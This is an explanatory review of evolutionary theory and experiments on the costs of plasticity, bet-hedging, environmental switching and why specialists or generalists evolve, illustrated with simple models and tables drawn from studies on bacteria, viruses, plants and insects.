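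Maughan and others tested whether an unused ability disappears because it is costly or because mutations gradually destroy it. They studied the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which can form tough spores when food runs short. They let five populations evolve for 6,000 generations without selection for forming spores, measured how often mutations destroyed the ability, and used that rate to predict how fast it would disappear if it cost nothing. Murren and colleagues report that all five populations lost the ability, but four showed no sign of a cost. In the fifth, selection seemed to remove it, though the mutation responsible may have spread only because it occurred alongside a beneficial one.

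This method can detect very small costs. Selection removes an ability faster than mutation does once the ability's cost per generation exceeds the rate of disabling mutations. If one cell in 10,000 acquired such a mutation each generation, a cost just above 0.01 percent would be enough, and no comparison of seed counts could detect a cost that small.

Some other experiments also found little or no detectable cost to plasticity. *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity* describes populations that evolved under fast temperature fluctuations to be 1.5 to 2.9 times as plastic as their ancestor. When the researchers moved them to stable temperatures at either end of the range, the most plastic populations did not grow markedly more slowly. Latta and others compared how over 900 genes respond to salt in broadly and narrowly tolerant water fleas and found no difference in three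 measures of cost, including the energy spent. *Sexual conflict, heterochrony and tissue specificity as evolutionary problems of adaptive plasticity* also suggests that the cost of extra gene regulation may be negligible in most organisms.

Some experiments do suggest that plasticity has costs. In yeast kept in a constant environment, many mutations that damaged growth-control signalling were beneficial. The signalling may have been costly to maintain, or it may have produced a growth pattern that was wrong for that environment, which would be a cost of the phenotype rather than of plasticity. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, cite an experiment on marine copepods that points to a likely cost of plasticity in gene activity.

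Learning is the clearest exception, because it requires a large brain, which uses a lot of energy, and a period of trial and error. The size of the cost depends on the learner's age, since a young learner does worse than a specialist with fixed behaviour but may later catch up. Murren and colleagues expect a similar cost for immune systems that produce many kinds of antibody and then make more of the ones that work. In such cases it is hard to separate the cost of flexibility from the cost of a phenotype, because the brain, for example, is itself a phenotype.

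Another explanation is that plasticity was once costlier and selection has removed the genotypes that paid most for it. Maherali, Caruso and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Value and Costs of Physiological Plasticity to Soil Moisture Limitation*, explain that strong selection should eliminate costly genotypes from natural populations but that crosses between populations may recover them. They tested this with lines of the wild oat *Avena barbata* bred from a cross. De Lisle and Rowe report that costs show up more readily in such inbred lines than in families sampled from nature.

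Selection can also lower a cost of plasticity without removing the plasticity. Murren and colleagues give an example from yeast, which digests the sugar galactose only when it is available. An ancestral gene both sensed the sugar and helped digest it, so the cell always had to keep the gene slightly active. After the gene was duplicated, one copy specialised in sensing and the other in digestion. The cell can now keep the sensor active at low levels and make the digestive enzyme only when needed, which probably lowers the cost of plasticity.

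De Lisle and Rowe think a major reason for the low measured costs may be that plasticity evolved only in traits where its cost was low from the start. If so, the measurements are accurate for existing plasticity but don't show how much it would cost to make other traits plastic, and those are the traits whose rigidity needs explaining.

The third explanation is that the usual method misses costs. Auld and colleagues warned that trait values and plasticity are often correlated, which can make estimates of the cost imprecise or biased. If nearly all the water fleas with long spines were plastic and nearly all those with short spines were fixed, there would be few genotypes with the same spine length but different plasticity to compare.

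De Lisle and Rowe identify a further problem, which is that genotypes differ in condition, defined as the total resources an individual has to allocate. Suppose one plant gathers 120 units and uses 20 of them for plasticity, while another gathers 90 and uses 5. The first has 100 units left for seeds and the second has 85, so the more plastic plant produces more seed, even though each unit it used for plasticity left one less for seeds.

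In De Lisle and Rowe's first model, plasticity is costly and individuals in better condition are more plastic. Even when a researcher holds the trait value constant, plasticity looks costly only if its cost exceeds the whole advantage of being in good condition, which they consider unlikely.

In the second model, condition affects the trait directly. A well-fed genotype may grow a much larger trait in a rich environment, which counts as plasticity but has no extra cost. This free variation hides the cost of true plasticity. Researchers can detect a cost most easily when they measure fitness in a poor environment and the comparison environment is rich. That may explain why costs seem higher under stress, even if they are the same everywhere.

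De Lisle and Rowe's paper is theoretical, so it shows how condition could hide a cost but not how often it does. Their explanation can be tested, because if it is right, costs should appear once researchers measure condition and include it in the analysis. De Lisle and Rowe say earlier studies typically have not done this. Costs are found more often in inbred lines, which fits their explanation because crossing breaks up associations between condition and plasticity. But this pattern fits equally well if crossing recovers costly genotypes.

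These problems make the even split in Van Buskirk and Steiner's collection weak evidence that plasticity has no cost. The spore experiment is stronger, but it concerns a single-celled organism and a single ability. The direct cost of being able to respond is probably small in many microbes and for simple changes in gene activity, but its size remains uncertain for most traits of plants and animals.

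Plasticity is far from universal. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XVII. Response to climate change* reports an analysis of plant traits by Palacio-López and others, which found that about half were not plastic and only about a third were adaptively plastic. In *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty*, Scheiner and Holt (2012) consider limits a more promising general explanation than costs, and list eleven studies from a search for costs that rarely found any.

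A lack of genetic variation is probably not the main limit on the evolution of plasticity. Murren and colleagues cite their 2014 analysis of closely related species and populations, in which reaction norms had diverged more in slope and curvature than in the average value of the trait. De Lisle and Rowe add that, in theory, only a complete genetic constraint would stop plasticity from evolving, while a partial one would just slow it.

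Poor information can greatly reduce growth even when flexibility itself does not. On the wet and dry plain, lowering the cue's accuracy from 1.0 to 0.8 reduces growth by 15 percent if the plants misread the cue independently and by 24 percent if they misread it together.

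## How the speed and predictability of change decide between strategies

A cue's accuracy depends partly on how fast the environment changes. On the wet and dry plain, one year's weather was no help in predicting the next. Suppose instead that wet and dry spells last five years on average and can end in any year. Next year's weather then matches this year's with probability 0.8, so a plant that makes seeds suited to the current weather is using a cue that is 80% accurate. Its population multiplies by 1.52 a year, compared with 1.25 for the 50:50 mixture.

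Change can be fast but predictable, like the tides, or slow but unpredictable. The models below differ mainly in how long conditions last relative to a generation and whether organisms get any warning of a change.

### Random switching or a sensor

In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler compared organisms that switch form at random with organisms that sense the environment and respond. They showed that when growth is fast, the best random switching rates match the rates at which the environment changes, according to *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments* (Yang, Kocher and Dill, 2025).

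A simplified derivation explains the match. Suppose a bacterium has two forms, each suited to one of two environmental states. The suited form grows at a rate f per hour and the other at f − Δ. Each state lasts T hours on average, and every cell switches form at a rate w. During a long spell, switching keeps adding unsuited cells and selection keeps removing them, so their share settles at about w/Δ. When the state changes, these few cells become the suited ones. Cells that switch soon after the change contribute about as much again. Over one spell, the logarithm of the population therefore rises by

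(f − w)T + ln(2w/Δ)

The first term is growth, reduced by the cells that leave the suited form. The second is the loss from having to regrow from a small share. At the best switching rate the slope is zero:

−T + 1/w = 0, so w = 1/T

Cells should switch about once per spell. The long-run growth rate is then

f − (1 + ln(ΔT/2)) / T

With a perfect, instant sensor, the growth rate would be f minus the growth lost to running the sensor, so the sensor is worth having only if that loss is smaller than the last term. The table uses a growth rate of 1 per hour for the suited form and −1 per hour for the other.

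| Average spell (hours) | Best switching rate (per hour) | Growth with random switching | Highest worthwhile cost, instant sensor | Highest worthwhile cost, one-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

A sensor needs upkeep all the time but is useful only when conditions change. If changes are rare, even a little upkeep can outweigh the benefit. A delay in responding matters most when changes are frequent. With 10-hour spells, a sensor that took more than about 1.7 hours to act would do worse than random switching even if it needed no upkeep.

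The derivation assumes that each spell lasts long enough for the suited form to take over. In one example from Yang and colleagues, state A lasts a third of a time unit on average and state B a whole unit. When the suited form grows at a rate of 1,000 and the other shrinks at the same rate, the best switching rates match the environment's. But if the rates are 1 and −1, cells of the form suited to B should never switch, because each spell of A is too short for the form suited to A to gain much.

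When conditions change even faster, a single generalist phenotype that compromises between them may do best. *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes* (Wang and Dai, 2019) summarises earlier theory in which this happens once conditions change faster than cells divide, whereas random switching between specialists does best if change is slow enough.

### Generalism and tracking as parts of fitness

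Yang and colleagues split a population's long-run growth rate into two parts. For states A and B and forms a and b, it is

s·gₐ + (1 − s)·g_b + p(1 − p)(s_A − s_B)D

Here s is the overall share of form a, and gₐ and g_b are each form's average growth rate over both states. The environment is in state A for a fraction p of the time. s_A and s_B are the shares of form a during A and during B, and D is the sum of the suited form's advantages in the two states.

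The first two terms are the generalism part, the growth the population would have if each form were equally common in both states. The last term is the tracking part, the extra growth from each form being more common in the state it suits.

We can see how speed affects tracking by measuring fitness as the share of time an individual spends in the suited form. In this example, the environment's two states are equally common and end at random. An unsuited individual changes form after an hour on average, and a suited one never changes. The generalism part of fitness is then 0.5 however fast the environment changes.

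| Average length of a state | Time in the suited form | Gain from tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 92% | 42 points |
| 1 hour | 67% | 17 points |
| 6 minutes | 52% | 2 points |

When the environment changes much faster than the organism can respond, even a perfect detector is nearly useless.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that near-static environments aren't worth tracking. This applies to environments in which one state is rare, because it follows from the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two states are equally common but about 0.01 when one prevails 99 percent of the time. Tracking offers the largest gain when the environment cycles slowly between equally common states, though random switching can also capture some of that gain without a sensor.

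The two parts don't correspond neatly to the biological strategies. Yang and colleagues initially classify bet-hedging as a non-tracking strategy, but in their population model, random switching also increases the tracking part. The cells don't sense anything. Selection makes the better-suited form more common after each change, and switching keeps the other form from disappearing, so a positive tracking part is not evidence of a sensor.

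The split does help explain how long a plastic response should last. *E. coli* can make proteins for digesting lactose and keep them for a while after the lactose is gone. In a model that Yang and colleagues take from Skanata and Kussell, keeping the proteins for less time helps cells track the environment but leaves fewer of them prepared when lactose returns. An intermediate duration can be best only if cells with the proteins grow faster on average than cells without them, because otherwise nothing offsets the advantage of dropping the proteins sooner.

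### Regions and tipping points

Botero and colleagues simulated the evolution of several kinds of response in one model, using the temperature equation and cue from the first section. They varied the speed and predictability of change and found distinct regions in which one response clearly beat the others: reversible plasticity, irreversible plasticity, bet-hedging or adaptive tracking.

If conditions change several times within an organism's life and cues are good, the organism gains by adjusting repeatedly. If conditions persist for a lifetime, one decision during development can be enough. Without useful cues, hedging can protect a genotype from changes that come too quickly for genetic evolution to follow. When change takes many generations, selection has time to replace one genotype with another, even if no individual can predict the change. *Tipping points in fitness landscape of heterogeneous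 populations* (Bhattacharyya, Singh and Sengupta, 2024) describes much the same pattern in its review of earlier work.

Adaptive tracking works only if the target moves slowly enough. *Evolution in a Changing Environment* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2013) models specialists, whose fitness peak moves with the environment, and generalists, whose peak stays still. Specialists can dominate in the model when some feature of the environment is stable enough.

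Botero and colleagues changed the environment after the populations had adapted. Populations could often evolve to cope with large changes within a region, but most changes that crossed into another region, even small ones, led to rapid collapse and often to extinction. Botero and colleagues call the borders between regions evolutionary tipping points.

This could happen to the plants on the plain. Suppose every seed follows a shared cue with an accuracy of 0.9, and grazing removes 15 percent of the plants each year. The population multiplies by about 1.48 a year. If the cue becomes worthless, the multiplier falls to 0.85, and after 57 typical years 10,000 plants have dwindled to about one. A 50:50 mixture that ignored the cue would still grow by 6 percent a year under the same grazing. Plants of that species could therefore live there, but the population dies out because the mixture doesn't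 evolve in time.

Success under past variation is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the kind of variation changes. The borders in the simulations are less informative about particular species, because where those borders fall depends on life history and genetics.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a different tipping point, which arises when a population contains too many kinds of bet-hedger. Each kind contributes to fitness in only one state of the environment. Adding kinds reduces the variance of fitness, but beyond a certain number, adding more brings the population closer to an abrupt change. The equations, including the feedback that produces the abrupt change, come from a financial model of asset prices, so this is a hypothesis to test in organisms.

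### How much variation to produce

A population without cues also needs the right amount of variation among offspring. *Evolutionary dynamics of competing phenotype-structured populations in periodically fluctuating environments* (Ardaševa, Gatenby and colleagues, 2019) models two competing populations that differ only in how often heritable changes in phenotype arise spontaneously. The best phenotype depends on the level of a nutrient. When that level is constant, the more variable population always dies out. Small, slow oscillations in the level also favour the less variable population, while large, relatively fast ones favour the more variable one.

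Their equations show why. Variation puts some individuals far from the best phenotype, but it also helps the population's average follow the best phenotype as it moves. If the best phenotype follows a sine wave, the growth rate lost to these two effects is

u + (γA²/2) · ω² / (4u² + ω²)

Here u is the loss from the spread of phenotypes, which rises with the square root of the rate of variation. The strength of selection is γ, the height of the wave is A, and its speed (angular frequency) is ω. The second term is the loss from lagging behind.

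When the environment oscillates slowly, a little variation is enough for the average phenotype to keep up, and the best amount of variation rises as the oscillation gets faster. But once ω exceeds γA²/2, the loss is smallest with no variation, because the average phenotype would have to move so fast that the gain from following the environment is smaller than the loss from spreading phenotypes out.

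This agrees with another model that Ardaševa and colleagues summarise. In that model, rapid change selects for a phenotype suited to average conditions, slow change favours two specialists, and bet-hedging does best at intermediate speeds.

### Cycling as a route to generalists

A population may never evolve a generalist, or may evolve one and then lose it, even if that generalist would be fit in every environment. Researchers have studied this with antibodies, the proteins that B cells make to bind foreign molecules called antigens. During an immune response, B cells mutate and compete to bind the antigen. An antibody that binds many strains of HIV is a generalist, and one that binds a single strain is a specialist.

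Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019), in *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, simulated populations of antibodies exposed to two alternating antigens. Each antibody has 19 sites and binds an antigen if enough of those sites match. The antigens share 12 sites and differ at 7. Only about 1.3 percent of the antibodies that bind one antigen bind both, but these generalists are as fit as specialists.

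Simulations began with ten identical specialists in an environment that could support up to 500 cells. One time unit was the average time before a cell divided or died.

| Time before the antigen changes | Usual outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Extinction | The second antigen arrives before a generalist has evolved |
| 60 units | Generalists | Generalists have time to appear but not to disappear |
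| 400 units | Mostly specialists | Generalists mutate back into the more numerous specialists |

The shortest useful spell is roughly d/μ, where d is the number of mutations from the starting specialist to a generalist and μ is the mutation rate per cell. In the simulations, d was 3 and μ was 0.05 per unit of time, so the formula gives 60 units, and a more exact version gives about 70. The longest useful spell depends on how quickly mutation turns generalists back into specialists.

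In small populations with many possible sequences, the shortest spell that gives generalists time to evolve can be longer than the longest spell that keeps specialists from returning, so no fixed speed works well. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore tried a "chirp", in which each spell lasted five-sixths as long as the one before. The long early spells let generalists evolve, and the shorter later ones kept specialists from returning. The chirp did better than any fixed speed they tried.

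In the second model, valleys of low fitness separate specialists from generalists. Very fast cycling again fails, this time because the two antigens act like one averaged environment and the population stays near its starting peak. At intermediate speeds, each change moves specialists towards a different peak, and some reach a generalist peak on the way. They stay there through further changes because their fitness remains nearly constant. Cycling thus speeds up evolution from specialist to generalist without speeding up the reverse. Much slower cycling is less efficient because the population spends most of its time on a specialist peak, waiting for the next change.

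Cycling works best when the two sets of specialists are unlike each other. Sachdeva and colleagues built a pair of landscapes from antibody sequences collected from an HIV patient, where the correlation between specialists was 0.43. Cycling produced generalists, but presenting both antigens at once did not. Swapping the labels of two antibodies raised the correlation to 0.78 and made cycling less effective.

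Wang and Dai looked more closely at how similar the environments should be. Their genotypes have 12 sites, and the effect of each site depends on some of the others, which creates many separate fitness peaks. They made a second environment by keeping some sites' contributions to fitness and reversing the rest. A generalist is a genotype that is a peak in both environments. If a specialist peak in one environment lies on a slope that leads to a generalist in the other, a population at that peak evolves toward the generalist when the environment changes.

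An intermediate similarity between environments is best for reaching the fittest generalists. If the environments are too different, no genotype is a peak in both, and the population cycles among specialists. If they are too similar, a specialist's peak seldom lies on a slope that leads to a generalist. Wang and Dai averaged their results over 1,000 pairs of landscapes for each combination of settings, but they didn't vary the speed of change. They assumed that each environment lasted long enough for the population to reach a peak, and only suggested that intermediate speeds would work best.

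Both studies address how a population evolves into generalists, but not whether a generalist that sacrifices some performance would outcompete specialists. In the first model of Sachdeva and colleagues, the generalist sacrifices no performance. Both studies also leave out features of real immune responses, including competition between different beneficial mutations. *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments* suggests testing the predicted timescales by directing evolution in the laboratory.

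### Feast and famine

The amount of food can also vary. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* (Niimi, Furusawa and Himeoka, 2026) models microbes that receive occasional pulses of one of two nutrients. The cells grow until the nutrient runs out, then die off until the next pulse.

The generalist grows at a rate m on either nutrient. Each specialist grows at 2m on one and m/2 on the other. This is a strong trade-off, because a specialist's average growth rate is 1.25m. But faster growth on a nutrient also means faster death after it runs out. Following an experiment on *E. coli*, the researchers let the death rate rise exponentially with growth rate:

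death rate = 0.01 × exp(growth rate)

To persist, a type has to grow enough during the feast to make up for its losses during the famine. If one type is already at this balance, a newcomer can invade when its average growth rate divided by its average death rate is higher than the established type's. The values below are calculated from the formula.

| Generalist's growth rate, m | Generalist's ratio | Specialists' ratio | Dominant type in simulations |
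|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26.8 | 29.0 | Specialists |
| 0.8 | 35.9 | 31.0 | Generalist |

When growth is slow, extra speed adds little to the death rate, so specialists win. When growth is fast, specialists have a very high death rate on their best nutrient, so generalists win. The ratios are equal when m is about 0.56. When Niimi and colleagues allowed 51 phenotypes instead of three, the change was gradual. As m fell, a generalist population split into two increasingly specialised groups.

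The trade-off in growth keeps the same shape throughout, so measuring growth alone would not predict which strategy wins. Performance and fitness can have differently shaped trade-offs, as in the bacterial food searches that Frankel and colleagues simulated.

Specialists dominated only when both kinds of specialist were present. When one was missing, the generalist always won, presumably because nothing used up that specialist's nutrient quickly enough to limit the generalist's growth.

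Where the generalist dominated, longer gaps between food pulses also made specialists more abundant on average, up to a point. A long famine leaves few cells of any type, so the generalist loses its advantage in numbers and the fastest-growing specialist gets more of the next pulse. Irregular gaps helped specialists too. In the simulations with m at 0.8, specialists were more abundant than the generalist once gaps averaged more than about 400 time units. Niimi and colleagues caution that short bursts of growth inflate the specialists' average abundance and that the generalist still has the higher growth-to-death ratio.

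### Where the predictions agree

The effect of regularity depends on the kind of variation. Irregular change helps specialists in the feast-and-famine model but broadens tolerance in Suleiman and colleagues' temperature model. These results don't directly contradict each other, because irregular food pulses change the amount of competition, while irregular temperatures change which phenotype is best.

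The disagreement about slow change is partly a matter of definition. If conditions last 10,000 generations, the best random switching rate is about one switch per 10,000 generations. A heritable switch that rare is hard to distinguish from a mutation, so random switching in one model can look like adaptive tracking in another. The models still differ in whether the form suited to the new conditions already exists when conditions change or has to evolve afterward.

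| How long conditions last | Quality of cues | Main prediction | Where models disagree or add conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a lifetime | Good | Reversible plasticity | In Yang and colleagues' theory, tracking gains almost nothing if change outpaces the response |
| Less than a lifetime | Poor | One broadly tolerant phenotype | Levins and Gilchrist predict specialists if performance adds up over a lifetime and the trade-off is strong |
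| One to several generations | Good | Irreversible plasticity | Random switching can win if the sensor is slow or costly |
| One to several generations | Poor | Bet-hedging | A single broad phenotype wins under a weak trade-off; irregular food supply helps specialists in Niimi and colleagues' model |
| Many generations | Good or poor | Adaptive tracking | Kussell and Leibler's approach favours rare random switching if old conditions return; Sachdeva and colleagues predict generalists if they return at about the pace at which useful mutations accumulate |

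## Why specialists can win even when breadth has no direct cost

Most of the models so far assume that a generalist performs worse than a specialist in the specialist's own environment. Most plant-eating insects are specialists, but *Asymmetric Evolvability Leads to Specialization without Trade-Offs* (Draghi, 2021) reports that a vigorous search for trade-offs that limit their diets has largely failed.

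A second family of explanations does not rely on the trade-off. A generalist could in principle match every specialist, but evolution either takes too long to produce such a generalist or fails to maintain it.

### Diluted selection

In 1996, the biologist Michael Whitlock argued that selection acts weakly on a gene that matters in only some of a species' environments. Suppose that one kind of beetle feeds only on willow, while another feeds on willow and poplar and produces half its offspring on each. A mutation raises the number of offspring by 2 percent on willow and has no effect on poplar. Its average advantage is 2 percent in the specialist but only 1 percent in the generalist:

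0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0% = 1%

Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by chance. A mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through a population of N, and takes about (2 ln N)/s generations to do so. The table assumes that one such mutation arises every ten generations in a population of 10,000, and it ignores competition between useful mutations that spread at the same time.

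| | Willow specialist | Generalist | Generalist, population twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advantage | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of taking over | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Wait for a successful mutation (generations) | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Time to spread (generations) | 920 | 1,840 | 1,980 |

The generalist also gains mutations that help on poplar, but on willow it improves half as fast as the specialist. The last column shows a caveat that Visher and Boots take from Whitlock. If using two plants doubles the generalist's population, twice as many mutations arise, which makes up for the lower chance that each one succeeds, but each mutation still takes about twice as long to spread.

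Slower adaptation matters most when the environment keeps changing. If willows never changed, the generalist would eventually acquire every useful mutation and catch up. But suppose that every 400 generations, willows evolve a new defence that reduces the beetles' offspring by 2 percent. By the figures in the table, specialists improve faster than the defences do, while generalists in a population of the same size fall further behind on willow.

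Dilution also weakens selection against harmful mutations. A mutation that is harmful only on willow becomes about twice as common in the generalist as in the specialist before selection removes copies as fast as new ones arise. If the generalist used willow for only 1 percent of its reproduction, a mutation that reduced fitness there by 2 percent would reduce average fitness by 0.02 percent. In a population of 1,000, chance outweighs selection that weak, so such mutations could spread and gradually destroy the ability to live on willow.

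The argument requires specialists that can avoid the other environment. On the wet and dry plain, wet specialists also live through dry years, so the advantage of a gene that helps only in wet years is as diluted in them as it is in generalists. They would avoid this dilution only if they could avoid dry years, for example by going dormant.

### When organisms choose where to live

James Fry argued in 1996 that specialists can persist without a trade-off if organisms choose their environment and some mutations help much more in one environment than in another. For example, beetles that do slightly better on willow gain from preferring it. As more of them live on willow, selection for performance there gets stronger, which makes the preference even more valuable.

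Draghi simulated this feedback in populations of 10,000. On each search, an individual has a 75 percent chance of finding a common habitat and a 25 percent chance of finding a rare one. It can reject the rare habitat, but then has a 25 percent chance of dying before it finds another place. Separate sets of 100 genes determine performance in each habitat, so an individual can excel in both. At the start, individuals are about half as fit as they could be in either habitat.

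With these numbers, rejecting the rare habitat is advantageous once performance in the common habitat is at least 1.44 times performance in the rare one. Many populations cross this threshold because selection is stronger in the common habitat, so performance there improves faster. Without recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction), all 400 populations evolved into specialists, compared with 204 of 400 with free recombination.

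Useful mutations for the two habitats often arise in different individuals. Recombination allows one descendant to inherit both. Without it, the descendants of these individuals compete, and mutations for the more common habitat tend to win.

By Draghi's formula, a specialist perfectly adapted to the common habitat leaves about 8 percent fewer offspring than a generalist perfectly adapted to both habitats, because some specialists die searching for the common one. Yet none of the populations that were already specialised halfway through the simulations had returned to generalism by the end. Specialists hardly ever visited the rare habitat, so mutations that improved performance there had almost no value, and mutations that worsened it built up.

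Draghi's result makes a stronger case for specialists than earlier models did. According to Draghi, those models produced specialists only if the second habitat was very rare or unproductive, or if the organisms were in a continuous arms race with another species. His result still depends on one habitat being more common than the other, and specialisation became less likely when he added crowding in the preferred habitat.

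### Fewer routes upward

Bono, Draghi and Turner (2020), in *Evolvability Costs of Niche Expansion*, call this kind of slower adaptation an evolvability cost, where evolvability is the capacity to generate variation useful for further adaptation. Besides diluted selection, they propose that generalists face a more rugged fitness landscape, with more obstacles on the way to the highest peak.

Suppose a mutation raises a beetle's performance by 10 percent on willow and lowers it by 15 percent on poplar. The mutation increases a willow specialist's fitness but reduces a generalist's. The generalist might still reach the same performance by a longer route, perhaps with a second mutation that repairs the damage on poplar, or it might get stuck at a lower level.

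This part of the argument still depends on trade-offs between plants. A mutation that helped on willow and was neutral on poplar would still raise the generalist's fitness, though by less than it would raise a willow specialist's. The generalist's fitness landscape is more rugged because some mutations help on one plant and do harm on the other, and this can happen even if the best possible generalist matches every specialist.

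The main evidence comes from phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. When researchers exposed the virus to a new host, specialists could infect it through at least nine different mutations in several genes. Generalists that had already added a host could do so through only one or two mutations in a single gene. Having fewer usable mutations doesn't necessarily mean slower adaptation, and both kinds of virus adapted to a new host. But when researchers evolved the virus on its usual host and a new one together, specialists improved faster on the usual host than generalists did.

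Early mutations can restrict later ones. Bono and colleagues describe an *E. coli* population in which, after 500 generations, the eventual winners were less fit than their rivals. The two groups had acquired neighbouring mutations affecting the gene *topA*, and only the winners' mutation allowed certain later improvements. Neither group was a generalist, though, so the case supports only one step of the argument. In 2020, Bono and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested the whole hypothesis directly.

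Visher and Boots report that in an experiment by Satterwhite and Cooper, *E. coli* generalists at first adapted to several resources as fast as specialists did, but later fell behind them.

### How unused abilities decay

Specialists also lose abilities that they no longer use. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, describes two ways this can happen. The first is antagonistic pleiotropy, a direct trade-off in which selection favours a mutation because it helps in the current environment, even though it does harm elsewhere. The second is mutation accumulation, which requires no trade-off. Mutations that are neutral in the current environment but harmful elsewhere build up because selection doesn't remove them.

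Both could explain why cavefish are blind, but they leave different traces in an experiment.

| | Antagonistic pleiotropy | Mutation accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| When losses appear | Mostly early, while adaptation is fastest | Steadily over time |
| Losses in separate populations | Often the same | Mostly different |
| Effect of a high mutation rate | Little extra loss | Much faster loss |

Vaughn Cooper and Richard Lenski looked for these traces in Lenski's long-term experiment, in which twelve populations of *E. coli* live on glucose as their only usable food. In 2000, they reported how well the bacteria respired on other foods over the first 20,000 generations. The populations had lost many of the same abilities, and most losses came early. Some populations had become mutators, with faulty DNA repair and up to about 100 times the normal mutation rate, but they had not lost significantly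 more than the others. Cooper and Lenski concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy was the main cause.

The low mutation rate was also evidence against mutation accumulation. Neutral mutations become fixed in a population at the rate at which they arise, and these bacteria initially had about one mutation per thousand genomes copied. At that rate, at most about two neutral mutations would become fixed across the whole genome in the first 2,000 generations, and about 20 in the first 20,000.

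But the respiration test was misleading. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated it and found that respiration had fallen even on glucose, on which the bacteria had clearly improved. So they measured growth rates instead, mostly on foods for which the earlier test had shown losses. The table counts the cases in which a strain grew faster or slower than its ancestor on a given food. The figures for ordinary strains at 20,000 generations and mutators at 50,000 are calculated from the published totals.

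| Generation | Strains | Faster growth | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Ordinary | 118 | 58 |
| 20,000 | Mutators | 47 | 41 |
| 50,000 | Ordinary | 80 | 52 |
| 50,000 | Mutators | 39 | 115 |

At first, adapting to glucose improved growth on other foods more often than it reduced it. The heavy losses came later and mostly in mutators, as expected if mutations were accumulating. Growth at a lower temperature also supported this explanation. Relative to their ancestor, the 50,000-generation mutators did better at 30°C than at the usual 37°C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases, while ordinary strains split evenly. Leiby and Marx had expected this if the mutators carried many mutations that make proteins unstable, because cooler conditions would partly offset the damage.

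Cooper accepted that mutation accumulation was turning the mutators into glucose specialists. He also pointed out that some early losses linked to selection, such as the loss of growth on maltose, had since become complete, so selection and mutation accumulation were both contributing.

Mutation accumulation can be slow. In the experiment, strains with ordinary mutation rates still showed more gains than losses after 50,000 generations on a single sugar. Mutation accumulation is therefore a weak explanation for specialists that evolved quickly in large populations. It should act faster in populations that repeatedly shrink to a few individuals, where chance can fix even slightly harmful mutations.

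Either process can produce a specialist that does well in one place and badly in another. Visher and Boots cite Craig MacLean's suggestion that accumulated mutations may therefore act like a trade-off when species compete. A negative relationship between performance in two environments doesn't by itself show that one genotype couldn't excel in both.

### Pathogens with many hosts

Whitlock's argument applies when the conditions a species must adapt to keep changing, as they do for pathogens, whose hosts evolve resistance. A virus that infects two host species has to keep up with the defences of both, but selection for overcoming each host's defences is weaker than in a virus that infects only one. In 1998, Tadeusz Kawecki used simulations to show that such an arms race can produce specialists without a trade-off.

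According to Visher and Boots, models of how pathogens spread through host populations have mostly assumed a trade-off rather than mutation accumulation. It is unclear whether the same conditions would favour specialists if their advantage came from mutation accumulation. Transmission adds a further complication, because often only a few virus particles start a new infection. Chance therefore plays a large part in which mutations survive, and processes that matter in cell cultures may matter less between hosts.

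Specialists can do worse in other environments for different reasons, even within one virus. When researchers grew lines of vesicular stomatitis virus on only one of two cell types, those lines did worse on the other. The best explanation for this loss was antagonistic pleiotropy in lines adapted to one cell type and mutation accumulation in lines adapted to the other. Lines that alternated between the two cell types improved on both, so a generalist could evolve without a visible trade-off.

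### Simulations in which variation helped

If generalists adapt more slowly, we might expect populations in variable environments to end up less fit, but Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *The variability of evolvability*. Their simulated organisms are rows of cells that share a network of interacting genes. As an organism develops, the activity of one gene forms a pattern across its cells, and fitness depends on how closely this pattern matches a target.

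The researchers compared populations that always had the same target with populations whose target switched between two patterns every 300 generations, using 105 pairs of targets over 10,000 generations. Switching had no consistent effect on the fitness of the best individual, but populations with switching targets generally reached a higher average fitness. In the 15 pairs studied in detail, they also explored more genotypes and suffered less from random mutations.

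Petak and colleagues suggest that a population with a constant target climbs the nearest narrow fitness peak and stays there, where many of its mutated offspring are much less fit. Switching between targets dislodges populations from narrow peaks until they find wide ones, where most mutations do little harm. This would raise average fitness without raising the maximum. For some pairs of targets, however, evolving toward one left the population in a poor position to adapt to the other.

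Several assumptions separate these results from Whitlock's:

- **Genes:** In Whitlock's argument, some genes matter in only one environment. In the simulations, the same network produces both patterns, so no part of it is reserved for one target and free to decay while the other is in force.
- **Obstacles:** Whitlock's generalists climb slowly toward a peak they could reach. In the simulations, populations often get stuck on low peaks, and a change of target can free them.
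- **Selection:** The best 100 of 1,000 individuals survive each generation and leave nine offspring each. A lineage that stays among the best could fill the population in three generations, so each 300-generation spell leaves plenty of time for a useful mutation to spread.
- **Competition:** Whitlock's generalists lose ground to specialists in the same environment. The simulated populations evolve separately and never meet.

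The measure of fitness also favours the variable populations. Petak and colleagues compare the highest average fitness each population reached, which leaves out the drop after each switch in the environment. In nature, growth multiplies over generations, so those drops could outweigh the higher peaks.

The benefit of switching targets may not come from adapting to two environments, either. In 13 of 15 landscapes, a burst of random mutations every 300 generations also raised fitness above that of undisturbed populations, and did so more consistently than switching. But the landscapes where random mutations helped most weren't the ones where switching helped most, so escape from low-fitness peaks can't be the whole explanation.

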